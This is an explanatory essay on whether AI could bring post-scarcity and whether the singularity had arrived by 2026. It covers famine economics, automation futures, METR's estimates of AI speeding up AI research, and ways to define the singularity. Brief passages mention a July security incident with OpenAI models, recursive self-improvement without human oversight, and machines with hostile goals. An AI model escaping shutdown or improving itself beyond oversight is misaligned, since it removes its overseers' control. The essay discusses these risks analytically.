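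The belief that there was enough food also did practical harm. For months, officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta blamed "maldistribution", and the war cabinet decided that hoarding had caused the shortage and that grain imports would not solve it. At the end of July 1943, it offered no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. Yet on either account of the famine, imports could have saved lives if they had reached the starving. In the ten-person example, too, the bottom two could eat enough if someone brought them 1,200 kilocalories from outside, even if the top two gave up nothing.

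### Is delivery part of production?

A sceptic can object that "mere distribution" is the wrong phrase, since delivering food takes labour and materials just as farming does. Getting rice from a warehouse to people across a river takes a boat, and someone has to keep the rice dry, guard it and make honest lists of who should get it. Where people lack these things, usable food is scarce even if recorded grain supplies are large.

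Parts of Bengal fit this description. In 1942, officials took away boats that could carry more than ten people, so that an invading Japanese army could not use them. In the second half of 1943, rice became far more expensive in the east of the province than in the west, a sign that traders could not move it to where it was most needed. *Reassessing the Bengal Famine of 1943* (Jungkow and Anderson, 2024) says that researchers have paid too little attention to the geographical link between the famine and this "denial policy", and to the break-up of India's economy into separate regional markets.

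Sen had already answered a version of the objection. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir had proposed a broader definition of food availability that would cover hoarding, the priority given to Calcutta, and poor storage and transport. Sen agreed that these all mattered but thought it unhelpful to lump them together, because the claim that total food supply had collapsed should be tested separately. His argument is persuasive because the remedies differ. A village cut off by the loss of its boats needed transport, while the people outside the Calcutta shops, where rice had already arrived, needed money or a ration card.

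The objection is still a useful correction to claims about capacity, because anyone who says that a society could provide for everyone, and not only grow enough, has to count the cost of delivery. The claim often holds even with that cost included. In the ten-person example, the eight people with enough have 8,200 kilocalories above their needs, so they could end the shortage even if five-sixths of what they sent spoiled on the way. If delivery doubled the cost of raising everyone to the World Bank's extreme poverty line, the total would still be only about 1 per cent of the world's consumption.

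But these sums hold only if someone can deliver the help at some price. In a war zone, there may be no safe road for deliveries, however much food is available elsewhere, so in practice the people there are short of food until the fighting stops.

### Four futures for an automated economy

Very capable machines might remove many of the costs of production and delivery, but people would still have to decide who may use the results. The American writer Peter Frase explores this in *Four Futures*, an essay from the time of the Occupy Wall Street protests. He assumes that machines can do all the work, then asks whether energy and raw materials are plentiful and whether people share them as equals.

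| | Energy and materials are plentiful | Energy and materials are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| People share as equals | Communism: people take what they want and work only because they enjoy it | Socialism: everyone gets an allowance of energy and materials |
| An elite controls access | Rentism: owners charge fees for the use of designs | Exterminism: the rich keep what there is and no longer need the poor |

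Communism and rentism use the same machines and have the same productive capacity, so all the difference in access comes from law and power. In both, Captain Picard's device can make tea for almost nothing, but under rentism he pays a fee to the company that holds the copyright on the pattern for Earl Grey.

People would need an income to pay such fees. Frase expects some work for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but doubts it would replace all the lost jobs, especially since machines could do much of it too. Companies would then run short of customers. A tax that gave people money to spend would help companies as a group, but each would prefer the others to pay it.

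Frase's socialism limits how much people can consume. Everyone has a right to a wage, which they spend on tradable permits to use a certain amount of energy and materials. If the allowance is large enough, everyone's needs are met. An equal society with limited resources could therefore pass the needs threshold while a much richer but unequal one failed it.

In Frase's darkest case, workers lose their bargaining power. Factory owners have needed workers as much as workers have needed wages. If machines do all the work, the rich lose that reason to keep the poor alive, and might buy them off, wall themselves in or kill them. Frase admits that mass killing may seem outlandish, and he calls all four futures simplified types, with many real possibilities in between. The case also depends heavily on his assumption of complete automation. If some essential tasks still required people, as in the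 weak-link models of economic growth, workers would keep some bargaining power.

### Could wealth shares freeze?

A related argument, from the blog No Set Gauge, assumes that humanity survives the singularity and that AI takes over all work, including starting companies. Nobody could then get rich by working. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same rate of return, which would keep each household's share of total wealth the same. Scott Alexander sets out this argument and several replies in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

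Suppose three households start with £1 million, £1,000 and nothing, and all investments grow a thousandfold. They then have £1 billion, £1 million and nothing. The middle household is now rich by today's standards and could probably buy as many machine-made goods as it wanted, but it still could not outbid the first household for a plot by the sea. The third household has no wage and had no capital to grow, so it still has nothing.

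The growth in the ten-person example fed everyone only because the bottom two already had a share. Growth can therefore end want even with frozen shares if everyone starts with something, or if the state guarantees a minimum. No Set Gauge's best case is an example of this, a much richer and more unequal Norway where everyone lives well but nobody can rise.

Alexander doubts that shares of wealth would stay frozen, since that would happen only if people saved at the same rate. He imagines a basic income of $50,000 and a thousandfold return in a year. Someone who invests half of it ends up with $25 million, while a friend who spends it all has nothing saved. He also notes that large families split fortunes, and that AI might upend property altogether.

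Alexander's strongest reply is that taxes could make private fortunes shrink as a share of the economy by keeping their growth below the economy's. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year and existing fortunes by 25 per cent after tax, their share would fall by about 86 per cent in 50 years. Alexander thinks it quite likely that governments would step in. One reason for doubt, from the original argument, is that countries have shared wealth partly because a strong economy needs educated, fairly free workers, and AI would remove that need. Both views are guesses about politics, and no country has yet faced this situation.

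### Who would pay for a universal high income?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, promises more than a basic income, which usually means a regular payment that keeps people out of poverty. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he predicted an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", and said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone in the room had, according to Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*. His universal high income would be a high standard of living for all, paid for in some sense by a huge rise in output.

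On 6 December, Musk raised the promise to a "universal epic income" that would let anyone go to the Moon or Mars, and expected it in five to ten years. *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) traces how his forecast has grown. In 2016, he thought there was a good chance that automation would lead to a universal basic income. In 2023, he said it would be a high income instead, and in July 2026 he said that money would not matter by 2036.

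Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would produce the goods. Tesla began early production in October 2026, and he hopes to make about 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. Gioino reports that Musk has not explained how the income would be paid for. When the interviewer asked where ordinary people would get the money to buy from him, Musk replied that they could rent the robots. He said that nobody would need capital as long as the robots earned more than the rent, and that a contractor with 20 robots, for example, might earn 20 times as much.

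This could work for the first contractor in town. But if every contractor leased 20 robots, they could lay 20 times as many patios, which is more than households are likely to want. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of materials and rent. Customers would gain, but the contractors would not all become 20 times richer, and someone too ill to run a business would earn nothing from robots.

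Sen's formula shows when cheaper goods would be enough. If machines cut a worker's wage by 90 per cent and the price of food by 95 per cent, a day's pay buys twice as much food as before. If the wage falls to zero, it buys no food at any price above zero. People without wages would then depend on savings, gifts or a payment from the state, as unemployed people in rich countries already do.

A government could fund such a payment by taxing the machines' owners, printing money or owning some of the machines itself. Companies could also commit their profits in advance. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and assigned any further profit to its nonprofit arm. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the plan was to pay most of this further profit out as a basic income, although OpenAI never made the purpose clear. At the end of 2024, the company announced that it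 wanted to change the structure.

Musk also argues that wealth already matters less than it did, because he cannot buy a better phone than anyone else can. This is fair for phones, which are cheapest to make by the million, but not for a surgeon's time or a flat in the centre of Paris.

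## Had the singularity arrived by the end of 2026?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman declared in 2026 that the singularity had arrived. By early December, AI had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and it was speeding up AI research at at least one leading company. But no one had shown that an intelligence explosion was under way, and no machine was better than people at practically all intellectual work. Economic growth and the supply of ordinary goods had not departed from past trends.

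### What Musk and Altman said

Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, opens with "We are past the event horizon". He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that living through it would probably feel manageable.

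In January 2026, Musk told a podcast hosted by Peter Diamandis that "we have entered the technological singularity" and promised "an incredible future of abundance for everyone". These quotes come from the Italian news agency LaPresse, which may not have reproduced his English exactly. On 30 January, he replied "Yeah" to someone who said that we were already in the singularity. The next day he sounded less definite, writing "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026). In July he wrote, without that qualification, "We are in the Singularity".

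Altman made the same claim in a podcast released on 25 July, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On 6 December he said on another podcast that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026).

### Can "in" and "on the eve" both be true?

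If the singularity begins on a particular date, Altman's last two statements contradict each other, because it cannot have begun by July and still be in the future in December. They are compatible only if he meant something different each time.

In July, ABC News took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself. In December, he spoke of recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something people had yet to start. Sanders quotes his doubts about what would happen if "we push the button on full RSI". AI may well have been helping to build better AI in July but still unable to do the whole job in December. On that reading, if an intelligence explosion follows, Altman was speaking during its early part, shortly before the fully automated part.

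He did not keep to that distinction, however, and in the December podcast he treated the singularity as both present and future. He also asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" In a Chinese translation of the conversation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he adds that the oddest part of living through it so far was how strange time felt.

Altman's statements are harder to reconcile if the singularity means a limit on prediction. In December he wanted a cap on how much smarter than people AI could become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". That assumes people can still make such predictions, but eighteen months earlier he had written that we were past the event horizon. If the singularity means very fast economic growth or plenty for everyone, the July claim was false. The December claim is almost impossible to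 test under any definition, because Altman did not say how long the eve would last.

### What the critics got right

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk had defined the word. He then tries several definitions himself. He writes that people can still switch AI off and see some way into the future, and that the merger with AI that Kurzweil expects has not happened. He adds that there is no age of abundance, and that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly started hiring again.

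Marcus also applies Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, using ten tasks from a bet he made 18 months earlier with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He judges that AI could do "no more than two" of them.

That count may now be too low. One task in the bet was to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, with little or no human help. In September, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* described how agents took 24 days to write a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which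 takes up about 15,000 pages in its human form. Staff still directed the agents, so a strict judge might not count the task as done. These proofs also don't show that AI can do the bet's other tasks, such as writing prize-worthy books, and Marcus's objections about merging with machines and abundance still apply.

Fortune asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, about a July security incident involving OpenAI's models. He replied that the models had still been pursuing a task set by people and that OpenAI could shut them down. In his view, a singularity would also require AI to be "setting its own goals and intents" and able to sustain itself, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

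Jackson's test is stricter than Good's in one respect, because an intelligence explosion could happen even if people chose the overall goal, as long as the machines kept getting better at pursuing it. But his point about goals still matters for how far AI research can speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but lags far behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

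### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best direct evidence comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

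The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

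Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence METR saw. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

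Even if the pace had doubled, one doubling would not be an explosion. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI that writes the code instantly cuts the project to five weeks, which doubles the pace. Further improvements in coding then make no difference. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must also take over the work in the other five weeks, which includes choosing goals, where Claude still lags. Lorica reports, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

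A May survey by METR (2026) points to a slower rise. Respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. That is a rise of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second. The respondents did not expect their gains to explode, though these are guesses about their own work, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the estimates.

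### Better algorithms and the choice of yardstick

An explosion driven by software alone is more plausible if better algorithms, and not just more chips, have been improving AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has seen the company's own figures. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and outside estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

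*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) had already estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, doubling roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, a result that needed 36 chips two years ago needs one today. This is very fast, but it is steady exponential growth, and in the feedback model an explosion requires each doubling to take less time than the last.

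People also did most of the research behind those past gains. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so experiments may still be a bottleneck. He also argues that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which suggests he thinks it hasn't happened yet.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for the shortening directly. It fits several curves to past test results, including straight lines and curves that go to infinity, and checks which best predicts results held back from the fitting. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This result is consistent with an explosion but doesn't demonstrate one, because a new method can speed up progress once without any feedback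 from AI to AI research.

Whether there seems to be any progress can depend on the measure. One measure is pretraining loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text after its initial training, and another is an index that combines many tests of what the finished model can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists both for four OpenAI models.

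| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models, and o1 does no better than GPT-4o. On the index, however, o3 scores highest and o1 scores much higher than GPT-4o. The two measures differ because loss doesn't capture gains from the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. Much of the recent improvement has come from that stage, so someone who tracked only loss could miss an acceleration in what AI can do.

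Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests a more direct measure, in which companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI. A series of these figures would make it much easier to tell a one-off gain from a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger.

### Superhuman mathematics

The case for superhuman ability became far stronger in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find answers even slightly better than the standard approximations. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Scott Aaronson described both results in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). He also reported the reaction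 of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether many simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and many other results depended on that assumption. A computer could check the proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic reached the same result separately and reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core method without human input. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was also proved with the help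 of AI.

These results contradict any claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They also show superhuman ability at finding proofs, since people had worked on the same problems for decades and failed. One of the podcast's hosts told Altman that no person would ever write a 250,000-page proof, according to 凤凰网. A machine can manage without the short, elegant proofs that people look for partly because their time and memory are limited.

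Superintelligence requires the same advantage at practically all intellectual work, and mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, so a system can try many ideas without waiting for anyone. Testing a drug requires trials on patients, and testing a theory about interest rates may take years of data. Altman said he had no strong intuition about how much slower progress would be where AI has to wait for data from the physical world.

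People also disagree about what mathematicians do. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, accepts that AI can solve major problems but says that solving them is only a stand-in for the real aim, understanding. A proof that nobody understands still establishes a theorem, but it is less useful to a student or an engineer who needs to know why the theorem is true, and understanding why is also intellectual work.

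### An ordinary economy

None of these proofs has yet produced a visible break in growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying rise in share prices.

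That is the total effect since the boom began in mid-2024, not a yearly increase. At 20 per cent a year, the lower of the two common thresholds for an economic singularity, an economy would grow by 0.3 per cent in six days.

The effect is so small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and their computers is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending goes on imports, so only 25 per cent adds directly to American GDP. In his simulation, the effect is about 0.7 per cent by the end of 2028 if the boom keeps growing by half a per cent of GDP a year.

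Furman's figures describe the building of the machines, not the work they do. That building may create economic activity for years before AI makes workers more productive, so Furman looks separately for signs of higher productivity and finds them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also find small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

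They completed most of that analysis in June, before the mathematical results. New theorems also take time to affect what firms do. As in Nordhaus's simulation, an economy in the early decades of a singularity could look fairly normal. The 2026 figures therefore rule out a singularity that had already arrived, but not one still on its way.

### Dearer phones

Some ordinary goods became less abundant in 2026, although Musk's January statement had linked the singularity to abundance. The market research firm IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14 per cent, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

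The cause is AI, because phones and data centres both need memory chips, and supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available manufacturing capacity. Memory that goes into a data centre cannot also go into a phone, which is scarcity in the economist's sense. Carollo and colleagues also find that prices have risen for the things data centres need, including memory.

The cheapest phones are affected most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, about a third of the 533 million they shipped in 2025. Mobile phones were one of Kurzweil's main examples of falling prices, and many poor people use them to reach the internet.

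Meanwhile, AI output is becoming cheaper to produce. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year and computing power becomes 50% more expensive, reaching a given level of capability still costs a quarter as much. Altman wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand queries would cost about 7 cents. He expected the cost of intelligence to eventually approach that of electricity, though for now companies also have to pay for the chips.

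AI answers can therefore get cheaper while the phones people read them on get more expensive. This helps people who already own a good phone but may hurt those saving up for their first. Memory makers can build more factories, so the price rise may not last. But AI has caused a shortage before delivering abundance, and Musk did not allow for that in his promise.

The boom may put similar pressure on housing. Furman points out that the American economy was already near full employment when the boom added to demand. The Federal Reserve usually responds to added demand in such conditions by raising interest rates, which discourages home building, though the effect is probably modest.

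### How well did forecasts do?

If people had reached the prediction limit, their forecasts of AI should fail badly, and some have done so. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling about every seven months. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that this trend had sped up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the new doubling time at about 3.5 months.

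Doubling every seven months makes the tasks 3.3 times as long after a year, while doubling every 3.5 months makes them about 11 times as long. A forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of more than 3 after one year and about 11 after two. According to the post, however, METR's tasks only cover coding, on which AI companies have concentrated.

Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. Altman said in December that it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had foreseen in January what the models would do by the end of the year. He added that OpenAI's own staff often misjudge what its newest models can do.

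Yet Altman's essay predicted in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The proofs fulfilled that prediction, although Altman made it when we were supposedly already "past the event horizon". Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. Marcus recalls that Musk promised human-level AI by 2025, and it did not arrive.

Vinge's limit applies only when predictions fail because of smarter-than-human minds, so surprise alone doesn't show that people have reached it. Few people foresaw the World Wide Web, and no superhuman mind caused their mistake. In 2026, people still chose which models to train and where to build data centres, and economists could still forecast phone prices a year ahead. Predictions about AI's abilities had become unreliable, particularly in mathematics, but much of everyday life remained as predictable as usual.

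### Could GDP fall while life gets better?

Altman said on the December podcast that AI would be "massively deflationary", meaning it would push prices down. He said society would become much richer and that "GDP may go down" even as people's quality of life rose a lot.

This is partly right, because a good that becomes free drops out of GDP. But if a chatbot writes a will that a solicitor would have charged £200 for, the client will probably spend the £200 on something else, and total spending stays the same. GDP falls only if people earn and spend less overall or if prices in general fall, and a general fall in prices would not reduce real GDP.

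Suppose every household in a town spends a tenth of its income on services that AI makes free. If everyone then works a tenth less, GDP falls by about a tenth, but each household has everything it had before and more free time. Altman would be right about that town. Suppose instead that one worker in ten loses their job to AI and the rest keep working the same hours. If all the workers earned the same and those still employed save what they no longer need to spend, GDP falls by at least as much, and some households can't pay their rent.

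GDP alone cannot distinguish these towns, so testing Altman's remark would require other evidence. Labour surveys show whether people chose shorter hours or lost their jobs, and household surveys show whether the poorest tenth can afford food and rent. Altman expects the common cold to disappear, which doctors could check by counting days of illness.

Economists can also estimate the value of free services, for example by asking how much money people would want to give one up for a month. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites earlier, related research. Dolfen and colleagues estimated large gains to consumers from online shopping, and Barrero, Bloom and Davis found large gains to households from good internet access. Comparable gains from AI would support Altman if they were widespread and exceeded people's losses in income.

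His remark would look wrong if GDP fell, more people went without basic goods, and their health did not improve. Rising GDP would not refute it, because he said only that GDP "may" fall. His time frame was also long, since he imagined people looking back in 20 or 30 years. In 2026, the AI boom was raising American GDP slightly and adding to demand while inflation was already above the Federal Reserve's target. The deflation he expected had not yet begun outside AI services.

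## What must a careful statement about the singularity or post-scarcity specify?

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky complained that most attempts to define the singularity "lack separate premises and conclusions". One old definition, for example, was the moment when technology develops fastest. Historians in 2200 might agree that this happened in 2041, but that date alone would not establish whether machines had overtaken people or whether anyone was still hungry.

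A definition states how someone will use a word. It can be unclear, but no discovery can show it to be false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A thesis makes a further claim about the thing defined, and that claim may be wrong. "The singularity is the creation of a machine more intelligent than any person" is a definition. "Ten years after the singularity, nobody will be poor" is a thesis, and people could test it by checking whether anyone was still poor then.

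A definition causes problems when it assumes the conclusion it is used to support. The blogger Singularity Utopia defined the singularity as an explosion of limitless intelligence "which creates utopia". By that definition, the singularity is certain to bring plenty, but only because an intelligence explosion that left people poor would not count as a singularity. It is still just as uncertain whether an intelligence explosion would make people better off.

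In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2012) separated the definition of the singularity from claims about it. He defined it roughly as the point when people create machines of greater than human intelligence. He then set out three theses that readers can accept or reject separately: that such machines would set off an intelligence explosion, that they would probably have goals opposed to ours, and that people could not avoid creating hostile ones. He put the probability of machines more intelligent than people at about 75 per cent but declined to give a figure for the explosion.

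### Eight things to specify

According to Thorstad, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate and cause a break in human history. These elements are enough for a hypothesis about machine intelligence, but a statement that people will also receive goods has to specify more.

1. The quantity that changes, which may be machine ability, output, prices or access. If a speaker leaves it out, evidence about one can pass for evidence about another. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite estimates that the price of AI work of a fixed standard has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. That says nothing about the price of phones, which rose in 2026.
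2. The threshold. Without one, any advance can count as arrival, and any remaining flaw can count as proof that nothing has arrived. Even small differences in wording matter. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116.
3. The shape over time, which may be a date, a period or a steady rise. Otherwise critics may refute a shape that nobody claimed. A reader of the futurist Max More's blog pointed out that US productivity grew by 110 per cent from 1950 to 1985 but only 79 per cent from 1985 to 2020. More agreed that recent decades do little to support a smooth acceleration, but replied that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break in the trend.
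4. The cause. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022, twice the rate that many writers call explosive, because it was pumping much more oil. A speaker who names no cause would have to call that a singularity.
5. The goods covered. If nobody lists them, the easiest good to copy stands in for all the others, and free songs become evidence about flats.
6. The people covered. "Everyone" may turn out to mean people in rich countries, people with an internet connection or an average that describes nobody in particular.
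7. Capacity or actual access. Two people who leave this open can agree on the size of the harvest and the number of hungry people, and still think they disagree about the facts.
8. The observation that would show the statement to be false. Without it, the statement survives whatever happens. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists irrefutable claims among the results of vague goals in AI research.

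A claim about machine ability alone can leave out goods and people, but then nothing follows from it about plenty.

The shape of the growth needs particular care because "accelerating" can describe either absolute or relative growth. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 gains more at each step, so its absolute growth accelerates, but its relative growth stays constant because it doubles every time. Thorstad points out that exponential growth therefore counts as accelerating only in the absolute sense. People who use the word in different senses can disagree about whether the same steady doubling is accelerating.

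*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a clear test for the most extreme shape, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Each round of improvement takes some time, because AI systems have to design a successor and someone has to train it and put it to work. If a round never takes less than a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, and 12 finite improvements give a finite result, however large each one is. The curve can reach infinity only if the length of a round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Anyone who predicts this shape must therefore predict ever shorter rounds, which AI companies' records could disprove.

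More also distinguishes a prediction limit fixed at a particular date from one that moves forward as people approach it, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). If people could always see about twenty years ahead, they would never cross the limit, so it would make no sense to say that they were past it.

### Testing David Wood's definition

The British futurist David Wood gives an unusually explicit definition in his book *The Singularity Principles*. In the chapter that appears online as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he uses the term for a change with four features:

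- It is a coming break in human history, radical and without precedent.
- The emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" triggers it.
- Once it starts, it lasts perhaps a decade at most.
- Its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee.

Wood is clearest about the cause and the shape. His definition excludes a transformation that began with very intelligent AI but took fifty years, as well as one that began with cheap fusion power. He is vaguer about the quantity and the threshold, since he doesn't say how to measure a radical break, which people the AIs must surpass, or at which tasks. He also opens the chapter by equating the singularity with the creation of AGI, which many researchers place at about human level, well short of "comprehensively more intelligent".

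Wood leaves out goods, people and access, which is reasonable because he is defining a change rather than promising anyone anything. But his fourth feature, like Vinge's prediction limit, makes such a promise hard to add. Consistent with this, Wood follows the novelist David Brin in distinguishing positive from negative singularities, and quotes Brin's view that nobody can prove one more likely than the other.

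Wood defends his fourth feature with the example of a nuclear bomb triggered by a random radioactive decay. People can foresee the devastation without knowing when the bomb will explode. A careful version of this feature would therefore say which outcomes are unforeseeable. Wood seems to mean that the change will certainly be large but may be good or bad.

The word "coming" also adds a prediction to the definition. If no such AI ever appears, the term it defines will refer to nothing, though the definition itself won't be false. To state a thesis, Wood would have to separate the trigger from its effects. For example, he could say that if AIs outperform people at practically all intellectual work, average life expectancy or output per person will change more in the following ten years than in any previous decade. That claim would be wrong if such AIs existed for ten years and both figures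 stayed on their old trends.

### Definitions that someone could measure

Several groups have tried to grade or measure AI ability. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale based on work at Google DeepMind, with six levels from no AI to superhuman, which means outperforming all humans. The scale grades breadth separately. It places the chess program Stockfish at the top level for a narrow task, but marks superhuman ability across a general range of tasks as "not yet achieved". This distinction helps writers avoid calling a system superintelligent because it excels at chess or proving theorems. However, the general range includes only non-physical tasks, so a machine could reach the top level without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying.

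Another proposal, by 33 authors, scores AI systems against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4 (2023) and 57 per cent for GPT-5 (2025). Aguilera Briones notes that the test found systems strong in areas that draw heavily on knowledge but very poor at storing long-term memories. Full marks mean only that a machine matches a well-educated adult, so the scale cannot measure superintelligence.

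*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. To count as "self-improving", a system must, among other things, keep a measure of capability gained per unit of resources above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. An auditor with good records could check this. The numbers are defaults that users may tighten, and the seven-day cutoff is arbitrary. A system that made tiny gains at one narrow task could meet this condition with no prospect of an intelligence explosion.

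Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence, partly to account for changes in what people can do. People become more capable as their tools improve, and with access to a superintelligence they could solve any problem by asking it. They therefore compare the machine with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years using 2010 technology. The machine must reliably outperform these experts in perhaps a tenth of the time. This keeps the human side of the comparison constant, but the experiment would be too expensive to run. The proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that AI may be near this bar on some mathematical problems.

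Forecasting questions are useful because someone must eventually rule on the answer. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021) asked how long after a "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. In late October 2025, the forecasters' estimate was 32.6 months. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett (2020) asked the same about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions. The estimate was 22.4 months, with a range from 5 months to 13 years.

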